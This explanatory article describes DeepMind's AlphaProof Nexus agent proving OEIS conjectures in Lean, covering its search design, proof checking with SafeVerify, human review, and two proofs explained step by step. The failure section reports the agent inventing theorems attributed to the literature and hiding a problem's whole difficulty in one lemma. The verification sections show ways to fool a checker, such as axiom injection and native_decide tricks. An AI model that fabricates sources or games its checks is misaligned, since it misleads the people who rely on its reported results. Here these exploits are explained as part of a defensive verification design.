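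A subagent works in episodes, each of which is one conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model can change the file only by naming a passage and supplying a replacement. Lean compiles the file after every replacement, and the model reads the error messages before making the next edit. At the end of the episode, the checking program SafeVerify confirms that the conjecture is unchanged and the proof uses no forbidden axioms. If the file passes and contains no `sorry`, the search ends. If it passes but still contains `sorry`, the next episode continues from it. If it fails, the subagent returns to the previous version.

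Each episode starts with an empty conversation, so only the contents of the file carry over from earlier episodes. The team instructs the model to record its findings and plans there as comments, which Lean ignores. Programmers call this design a Ralph loop, after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. It keeps a long record of failed edits from interfering with later attempts, but any idea the model didn't write down is lost.

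The prompt also includes some encouragement. It mentions George Dantzig, who solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

Running several independent subagents helps because the search depends heavily on chance. Suppose a single subagent has a 20% chance of proving some conjecture. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 49% with three subagents, 74% with six, and 89% with ten. Each extra subagent adds less than the one before but costs about as much to run.

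### Sending gaps to AlphaProof

The full-featured agent can also call AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind prover, to fill gaps in a sketch. Here is an invented sketch of a proof that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive numbers.

```lean
theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
    sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
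    sorry
  omega
```

Each `have` introduces an intermediate claim, or subgoal. The last line derives the theorem from the two claims. In the full-featured agent, Gemini can send both subgoals to AlphaProof and work on the overall plan.

AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time, whereas Gemini writes a whole file. It uses a neural network that first learned to imitate human-written Lean proofs and then improved through reinforcement learning. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof's search as a tree in which every node is a state of the proof and every branch is a tactic. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them. It starts with the part that looks hardest, which avoids spending time on the easier ones if that part turns out to be impossible.

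A call to AlphaProof can end in a proof, a disproof or neither. A disproof shows that the sketch cannot work as written. For instance, if the sketch above had claimed that 4 divides the product, AlphaProof could have refuted this with n = 1, where the product is 6. Without a disproof, Gemini might spend many episodes trying to prove a false claim.

Tsoukalas and colleagues limit each episode to 5 AlphaProof calls and 90 edits. AlphaProof typically gets 400 steps of tree search on a subgoal, so that it does not stall on a hopeless one. It also has a more compute-intensive mode, in which it trains on variants of the problem at hand. AlphaProof solved some Mathematical Olympiad problems this way, but the team left that mode off to save computing power for Gemini.

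When an episode ends, the system automatically sends any remaining gaps to AlphaProof. The system first checks a shared record of every subgoal that AlphaProof has already proved or disproved, so that subagents don't repeat the same work. It reuses a recorded result only if the subgoal and its hypotheses match exactly.

### Why unfinished proofs need ratings

Subagents in the full-featured agent share their work. After each episode, the system adds the resulting sketch to a common store if it compiles and leaves the original conjecture intact. A subagent then takes a sketch from the store for its next episode instead of continuing with its own. This lets ten subagents build on one good idea, but the system needs a way to decide which ideas are good.

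Lean is little help with that decision. It can check whether a file compiles and whether the proof is complete, but every unfinished sketch in the store compiles and is incomplete. The full-featured agent reuses parts of AlphaEvolve, an earlier DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly modifying the best ones. AlphaEvolve can rank programs by a number, such as running time, but an unfinished proof has no comparable number.

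Counting the gaps would not work either. Here is another sketch of the same theorem.

```lean
theorem six_dvd' (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have key : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
    sorry
  exact key
```

This version has made no progress, because its one gap is the whole theorem. The earlier version has two gaps but is further along, since it splits the theorem into two easier claims. A person recognizes this immediately, and a language model can often recognize it too.

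The team therefore uses a faster model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, as a rater. It reads seven sketches at a time and ranks them from best to worst. The most important criterion is whether the strategy could prove the full theorem, followed by the quality of the gaps. A sketch may leave out routine steps but not the central idea. A sketch with routine gaps should rank above one that has no gaps but follows a dead-end strategy, even if AlphaProof has failed to fill those gaps.

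The raters' instructions also penalize strategies that rely on brute-force computation. This makes sense for a general theorem, where checking a million cases doesn't prove the rest, but it may be a mistake for some OEIS conjectures. The conjecture about 28,749, for example, can be proved by checking every smaller number.

### From rankings to Elo scores

The raters rank different groups of seven sketches, and their rankings may conflict. To combine the rankings, the system uses the Plackett–Luce model, which gives every sketch a positive number called its strength. The chance that a sketch ranks first in its group is its strength divided by the group's total strength. The same rule applies to second place among the remaining sketches, and so on.

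For example, a sketch of strength 10 would rank above a sketch of strength 1 with probability 10/11, or 91%. Against six sketches of strength 1, it would come first with probability 10/16, or 62.5%.

Nobody knows the true strengths, so the system estimates them from the rankings. It generates 1,000 plausible values for each sketch's strength and takes their average. It then converts the average to an Elo score, named after the rating system used in chess:

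Elo = 1200 + 400 · log₁₀(strength)

A strength of 1 gives a score of 1200, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A strength of 10 gives 1600, and a strength of 0.1 gives 800. A difference of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, as in chess.

The estimate also depends on the distribution assumed for a sketch's strength before any rater has seen it. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose one that allows for very strong sketches. A new sketch has an even chance of a strength above 1 and a one in eleven chance of a strength above 10. With a simpler exponential distribution with an average of 1, the chance of exceeding 10 would be about one in 22,000, so an outstanding new sketch would need much more evidence to reach a high score.

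The system also chooses which sketches the raters compare next. It samples a plausible strength for every sketch, picks the sketch with the highest sample, and repeats this until it has made seven picks. It replaces any duplicate pick with a sketch whose strength is especially uncertain. As a result, the raters mostly compare sketches that might be the best.

A sketch's Elo score reflects only the raters' judgments. A sketch with a high score may still be far from a proof, and Gemini 3.0 Flash may underrate a strategy that would have worked.

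### Choosing the next sketch

The system chooses which sketch a subagent takes by balancing each sketch's Elo score against the number of times subagents have already tried it. If subagents always took the sketch with the highest score, all ten could get stuck on one attractive but hopeless approach.

It first discards all but the 64 sketches with the highest Elo scores. It rescales the scores of those 64 so that they run from 0 to 1, and calls the result q. Each sketch then gets a selection score:

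score = q + 0.2 · √V / (v + 1)

Here v is the number of times subagents have taken this sketch, and V is the total number of times they have taken any of the 64. The second term is a bonus for sketches they have rarely taken.

Suppose V is 400. Its square root is 20, so the bonus is 4 / (v + 1). The table compares the top-rated sketch, which subagents have taken 39 times, with a mediocre one that they have never taken.

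| Sketch | Rating q | Visits v | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often visited | 1.0 | 39 | 4/40 = 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Unvisited | 0.2 | 0 | 4/1 = 4.0 | 4.2 |

The unvisited sketch has a much higher score, so it is chosen next, assuming that the highest score decides, as is usual with rules of this kind. If the ratings stayed the same, its score would fall to about 1.0 after four visits, and the top-rated sketch would move ahead again. New sketches that enter the top 64 therefore get a few tries regardless of their exact rating, but get many only if they are good.

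The bonus also grows with V, so a sketch that subagents have neglected for a long time eventually gets another chance. Sketches outside the top 64 can return only if their Elo scores rise or others' scores fall.

After choosing a sketch, the system picks two others as inspiration and shows Gemini how AlphaProof did on their subgoals. It sometimes adds a random instruction to break the remaining goals into smaller ones, combine earlier ideas, or try something completely different. Gemini then edits the chosen sketch for an episode, and the system returns the result to the store.

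### What is known about the OEIS run

Tsoukalas and colleagues say they chose the full-featured agent for their large-scale runs because it had done well on competition problems. Adamczewski also attributes the OEIS results to this agent. Much less is public about how long it worked on each conjecture.

The team set a limit of 3,000 episodes for the Erdős problems but gives no limit for the OEIS conjectures, which makes the 8.9% success rate hard to interpret. A longer run might have proved more of the 448 remaining conjectures if the agent stopped early on most of them, but they were probably well beyond it if it had as many episodes as on the Erdős problems.

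Settled OEIS conjectures cost about $10 each on average, which suggests that the successful searches were short. AlphaProof alone cost about $60 per problem in the team's Erdős experiments, though it is unclear whether the $10 includes AlphaProof. The length of the unsuccessful searches can't be inferred from this average, and they may have been much longer.

### Do the extra parts help?

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran all four versions of the agent on the nine Erdős problems that the full-featured version had solved, to find out which of its parts mattered. The four versions were the basic agent, the basic agent with AlphaProof added, a version with shared, rated sketches but no AlphaProof, and the full-featured agent.

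The team ran each of the two versions without shared sketches 100 times per problem, with one subagent per run. They could then combine these runs into groups of ten to simulate a search with ten subagents. The cost of a successful group was the total its subagents had spent when the first one found a proof. The two versions with shared sketches cost more to test, so the team ran them only ten times per problem, with ten subagents per run.

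The basic agent also solved all nine problems, which surprised the team. While planning the project, they had found that simple loops like this one did poorly on competition problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the improvement to better language models and to the value of Lean's error messages.

The full-featured agent was still better on the two hardest problems, 125 and 138, where it cost between a half and a fifth as much as the versions without shared sketches. On the other problems in the team's main comparison, it cost roughly twice as much. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made little difference on most problems, but it reduced the cost on problem 125 and one part of problem 12. These figures exclude the cost of AlphaProof, but the team says including it would not change the overall conclusions.

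Sharing sketches helped only when many subagents worked at once. With a single subagent, the full-featured agent did worse than the basic one, even though it could continue from any of its earlier sketches, not just the latest. Versions with three or six subagents were cheaper than the version with ten on the easier problems, but no better on the hardest.

The choice of language model mattered far more than any of this. When the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in the basic agent with Gemini 3.0 Flash or the still smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent solved none of the nine problems in 100 attempts at each. Giving Gemini 3.0 Flash access to AlphaProof did not help. AlphaProof on its own also solved none, although it had more than twice the computing time per problem that it used within the full-featured agent. But the team tested it only in the mode that uses less computation, so the other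 mode might have done better.

The team chose the nine problems because the full-featured agent had solved them, which biases the comparison in that agent's favor. The basic agent could match that record but not beat it. It might have solved some of the other 344 problems, but nobody tested it on them. The results also vary a lot from run to run, and ten runs per problem are not many.

The team made no such comparison on the OEIS conjectures, so it is unknown how many of the 44 the basic agent would have proved. If it was cheaper on the easier Erdős problems, it might well have been cheaper on most OEIS conjectures too. Adamczewski later found that even simpler agents settled more of the same 492 conjectures, but they ran on newer models, so his result doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's design.

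### How searches fail

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the Erdős problems that the agent failed to solve. In some attempts, the agent wrote a long and apparently sophisticated sketch but left the whole difficulty of the problem in a single unproved lemma. The second `six_dvd` sketch has the same flaw on a smaller scale. The flaw is harder to spot when the lemma is worded differently from the theorem and sits among hundreds of lines of correct Lean.

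The team tried to prevent this by instructing Gemini not to cover several steps of reasoning with one `sorry`. The raters are also supposed to mark down any sketch that omits the central idea. But judging whether a lemma is routine or as hard as the original problem can require most of the insight needed to solve that problem.

In other attempts, the agent invented a theorem, attributed it to the literature, left its proof as `sorry`, and built the rest of the argument on it. If such a theorem is false, AlphaProof may disprove it. If it is very hard to prove or disprove, AlphaProof returns no answer and the sketch stays in the store.

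The raters may also miss a gap that looks like a standard theorem, because it resembles the routine gaps they are supposed to allow. They run on Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is from the same family as the model that invented the gap. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that their agents inherit the biases of the underlying language models.

Neither kind of failure can produce a false proof, because the unproved claim still contains a `sorry`. In an ordinary written proof, by contrast, a reader might accept a citation of a theorem that does not exist. The failures can still waste time, as subagents may spend many episodes improving an argument that has no sound basis.

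The team describes these failures only for the Erdős problems, so it is unclear how common they were on the OEIS conjectures. Mathematicians who worked with the team on other problems reported that unfinished sketches from failed attempts still improved their understanding, because Lean had already checked the finished parts and they could concentrate on the gaps.

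## Deciding that a conjecture has been settled

A finished Lean file counts toward the 44 only if it passes three checks. A program confirms that the file proves the given statement. A person then confirms that the statement matches the OEIS conjecture and that nobody had proved the conjecture before.

### What SafeVerify checks

A file can compile without errors, contain no `sorry`, and still be worthless. Here, for example, is a "proof" that 4 is prime.

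```lean
axiom shortcut (P : Prop) : P

theorem four_is_prime : Nat.Prime 4 := shortcut _
```

The first line declares a new axiom, that every proposition P is true. The theorem follows immediately, and Lean's kernel accepts it because the kernel only checks that a theorem follows from the axioms available in the file. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this axiom injection and use the open-source program SafeVerify to guard against it.

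Adamczewski, who used SafeVerify in his own test, explains that the program takes two compiled files, the original with `sorry` in place of the proof and the agent's finished version. It runs everything in the finished version through a fresh copy of the kernel, because Lean code can register a theorem without the kernel checking it. It then checks that the target theorem has the same name and exactly the same statement as in the original. Finally, it rejects the proof if it depends on any axiom other than the three allowed.

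SafeVerify lets the agent fill in only the parts marked `sorry`. It checks that the original definitions, as well as the theorem, stay the same, because the theorem's meaning depends on them. Suppose the conjecture is that `0 < a n` for every positive n. If an agent redefined a(n) as n + 1, the theorem would read exactly as before but have a one-line proof.

SafeVerify is based on lean4checker, a program by Lean's developers that also replays a file through the kernel. But lean4checker doesn't check whether the file proves a particular conjecture, so a file that proved only 1 + 1 = 2 would pass.

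### The three permitted axioms

The permitted axioms are called `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. Mathlib relies on all three, and few mathematicians would object to any of them.

The axiom `propext` makes logically equivalent statements equal, so a proof can replace one with the other anywhere, such as "n is even" with "n + 1 is odd".

The axiom `Quot.sound` lets Lean ignore differences that don't matter. Mathlib builds finite sets out of lists, and the axiom makes the set built from the list 1, 3 equal to the set built from the list 3, 1. The subsets that A051293 counts are finite sets of this kind.

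`Classical.choice` provides an element of any collection that is known to be nonempty, even if there is no method for finding one. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false. A proof can then consider separately the cases where a sequence has infinitely many zeros and where it has finitely many, without knowing which is correct.

The list of axioms also reveals unfinished proofs. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`, uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. If the main theorem relies, even indirectly, on a lemma that uses `sorry`, then `sorryAx` appears in the list.

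### Why compiled computation is not accepted

Some OEIS conjectures require a lot of computation, which Lean can do in two ways. With `decide +kernel`, as in the test lemmas for A051293, the kernel carries out the computation. `native_decide` instead compiles the computation to machine code, runs it, and accepts the result through an extra axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. This is much faster, but the kernel doesn't check the computation, and `native_decide` is easy to abuse.

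```lean
def alwaysYes (n : ℕ) : Bool := true

@[implemented_by alwaysYes]
def isSmall (n : ℕ) : Bool := n < 10

theorem fifty_is_small : isSmall 50 = true := by native_decide
```

By its definition, `isSmall 50` is false. But the line above the definition makes the compiler run `alwaysYes` instead, so the machine code returns "true" and Lean accepts a false theorem. The feature is meant to replace slow code with faster code, but Lean does not check that the two give the same results. SafeVerify rejects any proof that uses `native_decide`, because the extra axiom is not on its list of allowed axioms.

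The ban makes some conjectures harder to settle. OEIS entry A263001 concerns sums of two prime counts: the number of primes up to k(k + 1) and the number up to m(m + 1)/2. In 2015 Sun conjectured that 1, 4 and 6 are the only numbers that can be written in this form in exactly one way. A model in Adamczewski's test found that 51,156 can also be written in only one way, as 58 + 51,098, with k = 16 and m = 1,119.

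Checking this counterexample requires counting primes up to 626,640 and ruling out every other pair k and m. An ordinary program could do this in about a second, but in its attempt, which cost $41, the model had to write a prime sieve in Lean, prove the sieve correct, and arrange the computation so that the kernel could handle it.

### A second checker

SafeVerify may itself have bugs. Comparator is a newer, independent program for the same job, and Adamczewski used it to recheck every submission that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had made on the 492 conjectures. SafeVerify had accepted proofs or disproofs of 147 of them. Comparator did not confirm the submissions for five of these, but it accepted two others that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The total fell to 144.

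In all five rejected cases, DeepMind's released Lean statement of the conjecture had what Adamczewski calls "an unusual defect". He does not explain the defect, but it was not in Claude's proofs. DeepMind's team also relied on SafeVerify, so if any of the 44 had this defect, the machine check would probably have missed it too. At the same rate (5 of 147, or 3.4%), one or two of the 44 would have it, although DeepMind's reviewers may have caught them. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions of his test.

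A checker is also useless if the agent can tamper with it. The models in Adamczewski's test could run any command on their own machine, and a Lean file can execute arbitrary code while it compiles. He therefore used three isolated containers with no network access. The model wrote its proof in one, a clean copy of Lean compiled it in another, and SafeVerify ran in the third. DeepMind's team also compiled and checked its files in isolated containers.

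### Who reviewed the statements

The remaining checks depend on people. According to the preprint's list of contributions, George Tsoukalas, Moritz Firsching, Gergely Bérczi, Arun Suggala and Adam Zsolt Wagner selected problems and validated solutions. The list covers the whole project, so it does not show who reviewed the OEIS results or whether more than one person reviewed each.

The five were well qualified. Firsching is the first author of the paper on the *Formal Conjectures* repository, which classified hundreds of misformalizations. Bérczi is a mathematician at Aarhus University and also helped write the proofs in ordinary language. But they were reviewing their own team's results and had an interest in a high count. They are unlikely to have approved statements they knew to be wrong, but an outside reviewer might have been stricter about doubtful cases.

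Because Lean has already checked the argument, a reviewer only has to compare a few lines of definitions and one theorem with the OEIS entry. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest using formal verification to filter which proofs people should review. With such a filter, reviewers would not have had to look at the more than 400 OEIS conjectures on which the agent found nothing.

According to Adamczewski, the AlphaProof Nexus team said that a human had reviewed all 44 results and found no misformalizations. The team does not say how many finished proofs the review rejected. The agent may have finished exactly 44 proofs, all of correctly formalized statements, or it may have finished more and the team discarded some before counting.

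The second possibility seems more likely. If 5% of the statements the agent proved had been misformalized, the chance that all 44 were correct would be about 10%. At the 14% error rate that Firsching and colleagues found in their audit of Formal Conjectures, it would be about 0.1%. The error rate is probably lower for statements about integer sequences, but misformalized conjectures tend to be easier to prove, so they should be overrepresented among finished proofs.

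The number of rejections would be useful to anyone planning a similar project. If reviewers discarded 6 of 50 finished proofs, a user could trust most of the agent's results before review, but if they discarded 56 of 100, most of the results would be proofs of something other than the intended conjecture. Adamczewski released the submissions that failed his machine check along with those that passed, but he did not review the statements, so the number of rejections cannot be determined from his data either.

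### Whether anyone had proved it before

It is hard to show that no earlier proof exists. A mathematician may have proved a conjecture without knowing that it was in the OEIS, or the conjecture may follow from a general theorem in a paper that uses different terms.

This can easily happen even with well-known questions such as the Erdős problems. The two solved parts of problem 12, for instance, come from a 1970 paper by Erdős and a coauthor. Several mathematicians later published partial results. After DeepMind's team posted the agent's proofs, someone noticed that a small change to a construction in the 1970 paper would have answered both questions.

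Problem 846 is about infinite sets of points in the plane where any n points include at least some fixed fraction of n with no three on a line. The problem is to decide whether every such set is a union of finitely many sets with no three points on a line. The agent proved that the answer is no. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that an internal OpenAI model had found the same result independently. Readers of the Erdős problems website also pointed out that the result follows from an argument in a 2024 paper by Christian Reiher, Vojtěch Rödl and Marcelo Sales.

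The check did not clearly fail in either case, since nobody seems to have written down a solution to the problem as stated. But "previously unproved" can mean that experts tried and failed to prove a conjecture, or that nobody noticed that published work almost answered it.

Some of the 44 OEIS proofs may have similar precedents. Specialists read the discussion threads that the Erdős problems website has for each problem. An obscure OEIS conjecture has far fewer readers who might recognize it as a consequence of a known theorem, so a precedent could go unnoticed for years.

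### Is the number 44 or 38?

Tsoukalas and colleagues write that all their Lean proofs are in a public repository. But Adamczewski found only 38 OEIS proofs there in August 2026, six fewer than the 44 reported in the preprint, and he does not explain the difference. The publication in *Science* did not change the headline figure. 张 (2026) still gave 44 of 492 in *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, an October report on the publication for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

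The folder of OEIS proofs also contains at least one file that proves a conjecture from outside the OEIS. This is the computer-generated graph theory conjecture from 1996, which concerns spanning trees, the trees that connect all the points of a network without forming a loop. It gives a lower bound on the largest number of endpoints such a tree can have. If Adamczewski's count of 38 includes this file, only 37 of the 44 proofs are public.

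The team may have forgotten to upload some files, or may have withheld or withdrawn them. The preprint has other small bookkeeping errors. For example, its link for the second part of Erdős problem 741 leads to a proof for problem 12, and it dates the A051293 conjecture to 2002 in one place and 2022 in another.

The discrepancy in the number of proofs hardly affects the success rate, which is 8.9% with 44 proofs, 7.7% with 38, and 7.5% with 37. It matters more for verification, because outsiders have to take DeepMind's word for the six or seven missing proofs.

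A simple index would have prevented the confusion. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another release of machine-checked proofs, whose index lists twelve main results with the Lean theorem name, file, and axioms used for each. A reader can count the results and find the statements to check without searching through the code.

It is also unclear how many of the 44 are disproofs. The abstract by Tsoukalas and colleagues says that the agent "proved" 44 OEIS conjectures but "resolved" 9 Erdős problems, which suggests that all 44 conjectures are true. Adamczewski describes the same 44 as "resolved", a term that in his paper includes disproofs. Each released file records whether its conjecture was proved or disproved, because the agent had to fill the answer slot with `True` or `False`. But if six files are missing, the released ones cannot give the split for all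 44.

### Recording results in the OEIS

References to DeepMind's results had begun to appear on OEIS entries by August 2026. Michael De Vlieger, an OEIS editor, had also started to add results from Epoch AI's test, for example to entry A340738.

At first these results were hard to cite precisely. Adamczewski explained on the SeqFan mailing list that only the Lean files and short proof sketches were available when De Vlieger began. Adamczewski has since posted a longer explanation of each proof online. He recommends that OEIS entries link to the Lean file as the authoritative version and use the explanation only for help with wording. This is sensible because a language model wrote the explanations and Lean does not check them.

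Lean and Mathlib change often, so a proof written for one version may not compile in a later one. Someone who wants to recheck an AlphaProof Nexus proof in ten years will probably need to install Lean 4.27, the version it was written for.

Credit is hard to assign because several systems have worked on the same conjectures. Adamczewski wrote that Tsoukalas and colleagues should get credit for those they resolved first, as should anyone else who settled one earlier. An editor who adds a result from Adamczewski's test therefore has to check DeepMind's list as well as the older literature. This check is harder because DeepMind reports 44 proofs but has released files for only 38, and it may have been first to prove one of the other six.

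If an editor had recorded the supposed disproof of Karttunen's conjecture on A379240, readers would have had little reason to keep working on a question that is still open. Karttunen urged people on the list to check results manually before announcing that a favorite conjecture had been settled. The person who made the conjecture is often the best person to check, since they know what they meant.

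Errors found later can still be corrected. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, where DeepMind published the 492 statements, encourage users to report and fix misformalizations. But someone has to separately update any OEIS entry that cites a proof of the old statement.

### What the proofs are worth

Tsoukalas and colleagues print two of the OEIS proofs in full, for A051293 and A228143. They concede that both conjectures have probably received little attention, but they still value a guarantee that an expert's conjecture is correct. They think much of the work on A051293 was finding the formula. The agent could then confirm the contributor's intuition and spare people a potentially tedious proof.

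Such a guarantee adds more when the existing evidence is less convincing. Few people would have doubted the formula for A051293, because it matches the known terms so closely. But Sun's false bound on A232616 had also seemed likely to be true. For conjectures like that one, even a long list of computed terms is weak evidence, so people learn something from a proof or disproof that they could not reasonably have assumed.

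Proving a conjecture also makes it more useful to other mathematicians, who can then use it in their own proofs without their results depending on an unproved assumption. This benefit is small if nobody needs the statement, and for most of the 44 it is hard to predict whether anyone will.

Reaction to the work has been mixed. According to 张, a commentary published alongside the paper in *Science* declared that the era of AI in research-level mathematics had arrived. 张 also reports that some mathematicians fear heavy use of AI will weaken people's motivation to explore problems and understand proofs. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal.

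DeepMind's proof for A051293 takes the formula's six coefficients as given and verifies that they fit. This establishes that the formula is correct, but it doesn't explain why the same coefficients count rankings with ties.

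## Two of the proofs, step by step

The rankings with ties have a simple connection to integer averages, and finding it takes only a short calculation beyond DeepMind's proof. The second OEIS proof in the preprint's supplement, for A228143, is about roots of an infinite series. Both proofs need little more than school algebra and a few standard theorems.

### Counting subsets by size

John W. Layman contributed A051293 to the OEIS in October 1999. On 16 October 2002 Robert G. Wilson v extended its list of terms, and four days later Benoit Cloitre added his conjecture. Cloitre's signed comment on the OEIS entry settles the conflict between the dates in the preprint and in Adamczewski's table. That December, one problem in the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates was to prove that a(n) − n is always even for this sequence.

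Cloitre's conjecture is much more precise. His formula, whose error has to become negligible next to its last term, is

(2ⁿ⁺¹/n) · (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵)

The agent's proof groups the subsets by size. Among those with k elements, about one in k should have a sum divisible by k, and therefore an integer average. This estimate is already close for n = 4.

| Size k | Subsets | Subsets divided by k | Subsets with integer average |
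|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 8.58 | 8 |

The proof uses a roots-of-unity filter to get from the estimate to the true count. The simplest case is pairs. If a pair has sum s, the expression (1 + (−1)ˢ)/2 is 1 when s is even and 0 when s is odd, so adding it up over all pairs counts the ones with an integer average. For n = 4, the 1/2 terms add up to half the number of pairs, which is 3. The (−1)ˢ/2 terms add up to a correction of (2 − 4)/2 = −1, because two pairs have an even sum and four have an odd sum. The count is therefore 3 − 1 = 2.

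For subsets of size k, the k-th roots of unity take the place of 1 and −1. These are the k complex numbers whose k-th power is 1, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around zero. If k divides s, the s-th power of every root is 1, so these powers average to 1. If not, the powers are again evenly spaced around the circle and cancel out, so they average to 0. The root 1 always contributes the estimate, which is the number of k-element subsets divided by k, and the other roots contribute the correction.

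The total estimate also has a simpler form:

1 + 3/2 + 7/3 + 15/4 + ... + (2ⁿ − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is again 8.58. To see why the two forms agree, suppose the set grows from n − 1 to n elements. This adds binomial(n−1, k−1) subsets of size k, all containing the new element n. Dividing this number by k gives the same result as dividing binomial(n, k) by n. Over all sizes, the estimate therefore grows by the number of nonempty subsets divided by n, which is (2ⁿ − 1)/n.

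### Bounding the corrections

The next step is to show that the corrections are too small to matter. For each root of unity ω other than 1, the proof needs the sum of ωˢ over all subsets of size k, where s is the sum of the subset's elements. This is the coefficient of zᵏ in the product

(1 + zω)(1 + zω²)(1 + zω³)...(1 + zωⁿ)

because taking zωᵐ from the m-th bracket corresponds to putting m in the subset. With n = 4 and ω = −1, the product is (1 − z)(1 + z)(1 − z)(1 + z) = 1 − 2z² + z⁴. The coefficient −2 is the two even pairs minus the four odd ones.

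A coefficient of a polynomial is at most the polynomial's maximum size on the circle |z| = 1. Each factor has size at most 2 there, so the product has size at most 2ⁿ. This bound is useless because 2ⁿ is the total number of subsets.

But the powers of ω repeat after some number of steps L, which is at least 2. The L brackets in one complete cycle multiply to 1 − (−z)ᴸ, which has size at most 2. A whole cycle therefore has the same bound as a single bracket, and the bound for the product falls from 2ⁿ to 2 · 2^(n/2). This is the cleverest step in the proof, though number theorists know the trick well. Over all sizes and all roots, the corrections then add up to at most 2n · 2^(n/2).

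The printed explanation justifies the smaller bound only by noting that L is at least 2, which isn't quite enough. If n were 5 and L were 6, there would be no complete cycle, and the argument would give only 2⁵. This case never arises, because L ≤ k ≤ n. Lean would have rejected a formal proof with this gap, but it doesn't check the prose.

For n = 30, the bound is 1,966,080, but the corrections add up to only about 189, so the bound is far too loose to be useful at that size. As n grows, the relevant quantity is the bound divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹/n⁶, the scale of the last term in Cloitre's formula. This ratio is n⁷/2^(n/2), which falls from about 0.09 at n = 100 to about 10⁻¹⁴ at n = 200.

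### Checking the coefficients

The last step compares the estimate with Cloitre's formula. The estimate is the sum of 2ʲ/j for j from 1 to n, minus the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The subtracted sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of n, so the proof can treat it as another negligible error.

Let S(n) be the sum of 2ʲ/j and f(n) Cloitre's formula. The agent did not try to evaluate S(n) directly. It showed that S and f grow by almost the same amount at each step, so that they can never drift far apart. From j − 1 to j, S grows by 2ʲ/j. The difference between f's growth and this amount is

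2ʲ · A(j) / (j⁶(j − 1)⁶)

where A is a polynomial. In principle A could have degree 11, but with Cloitre's coefficients every term from x¹¹ down to x⁶ cancels:

A(x) = −4683x⁵ + 13586x⁴ − 19540x³ + 15356x² − 6342x + 1082

The mismatch at step j is therefore about 4683 · 2ʲ/j⁷ for large j. These mismatches nearly double from one step to the next, so the last few make up most of their sum, which is at most a constant times 2ⁿ/n⁷. The last term of Cloitre's formula is of order 2ⁿ/n⁶, larger by a factor of about n, and this completes the proof.

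The values for n = 30 show how well the pieces fit.

| Quantity | Value for n = 30 |
|---|---|
| Cloitre's formula | 74,250,178 |
| Estimate from subset sizes | 74,250,905 |
| True count | 74,251,094 |

Once someone has the formula, this part of the proof is routine and well suited to Lean, whose `ring` tactic proves polynomial identities automatically. This step fails if a coefficient is wrong. With 540 in place of 541, for example, the x⁶ terms in A would no longer cancel, and the mismatches would add up to an error on the scale of the last term.

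### Why rankings with ties appear

The same comparison can also find the coefficients. Suppose the bracket in the formula begins 1 + c/n + d/n², with c and d unknown. Divided by 2ʲ, the growth of the formula from j − 1 to j is

2/j + 2c/j² + 2d/j³ − 1/(j − 1) − c/(j − 1)² − d/(j − 1)³

For large j, the fractions with j − 1 expand into powers of 1/j:

- 1/(j − 1) = 1/j + 1/j² + 1/j³ + ...
- 1/(j − 1)² = 1/j² + 2/j³ + ...
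- 1/(j − 1)³ = 1/j³ + ...

Collecting terms gives 1/j + (c − 1)/j² + (d − 2c − 1)/j³ + .... Since S grows by exactly 1/j on this scale, the other terms must be zero, so c = 1 and d = 3, as Cloitre conjectured.

The next coefficient has to be 1 + 3c + 3d, which is 1 + 3 + 9 = 13. This is also how one counts the rankings of three objects with ties allowed. First choose which objects share first place, then rank the others:

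- All three share first place, which gives 1 ranking.
- Two share first place. There are 3 ways to choose them and 1 way to rank the object left over, which gives 3 rankings.
- One object is first. There are 3 ways to choose it and 3 ways to rank the other two, which gives 9 rankings.

The fourth coefficient is 1 + 4·1 + 6·3 + 4·13 = 75, where the sum again runs over the number of objects left after filling first place. The coefficients and the numbers of rankings start from the same value and follow the same rule, so they are equal.

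This calculation also explains the number 4683 in the polynomial A. It is the number of rankings of six objects, so it is the coefficient of the next term, 4683/n⁶, which Cloitre's formula leaves out. The argument works for any number of corrections, so it also proves the general form of the conjecture, provided the error term is inside the bracket.

### A second proof of the formula

In Adamczewski's later test, either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 proved the same conjecture. His table combines the two models' results without showing which one found this proof. Adamczewski notes that both models' training data ended before the preprint appeared, so neither could have learned DeepMind's proof in training.

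The two proofs begin alike, with the roots-of-unity filter and the same estimate. The later one then writes the sum S(n) backwards, starting from its largest term:

S(n) = 2ⁿ · (1/n + (1/2)/(n − 1) + (1/4)/(n − 2) + (1/8)/(n − 3) + ...)

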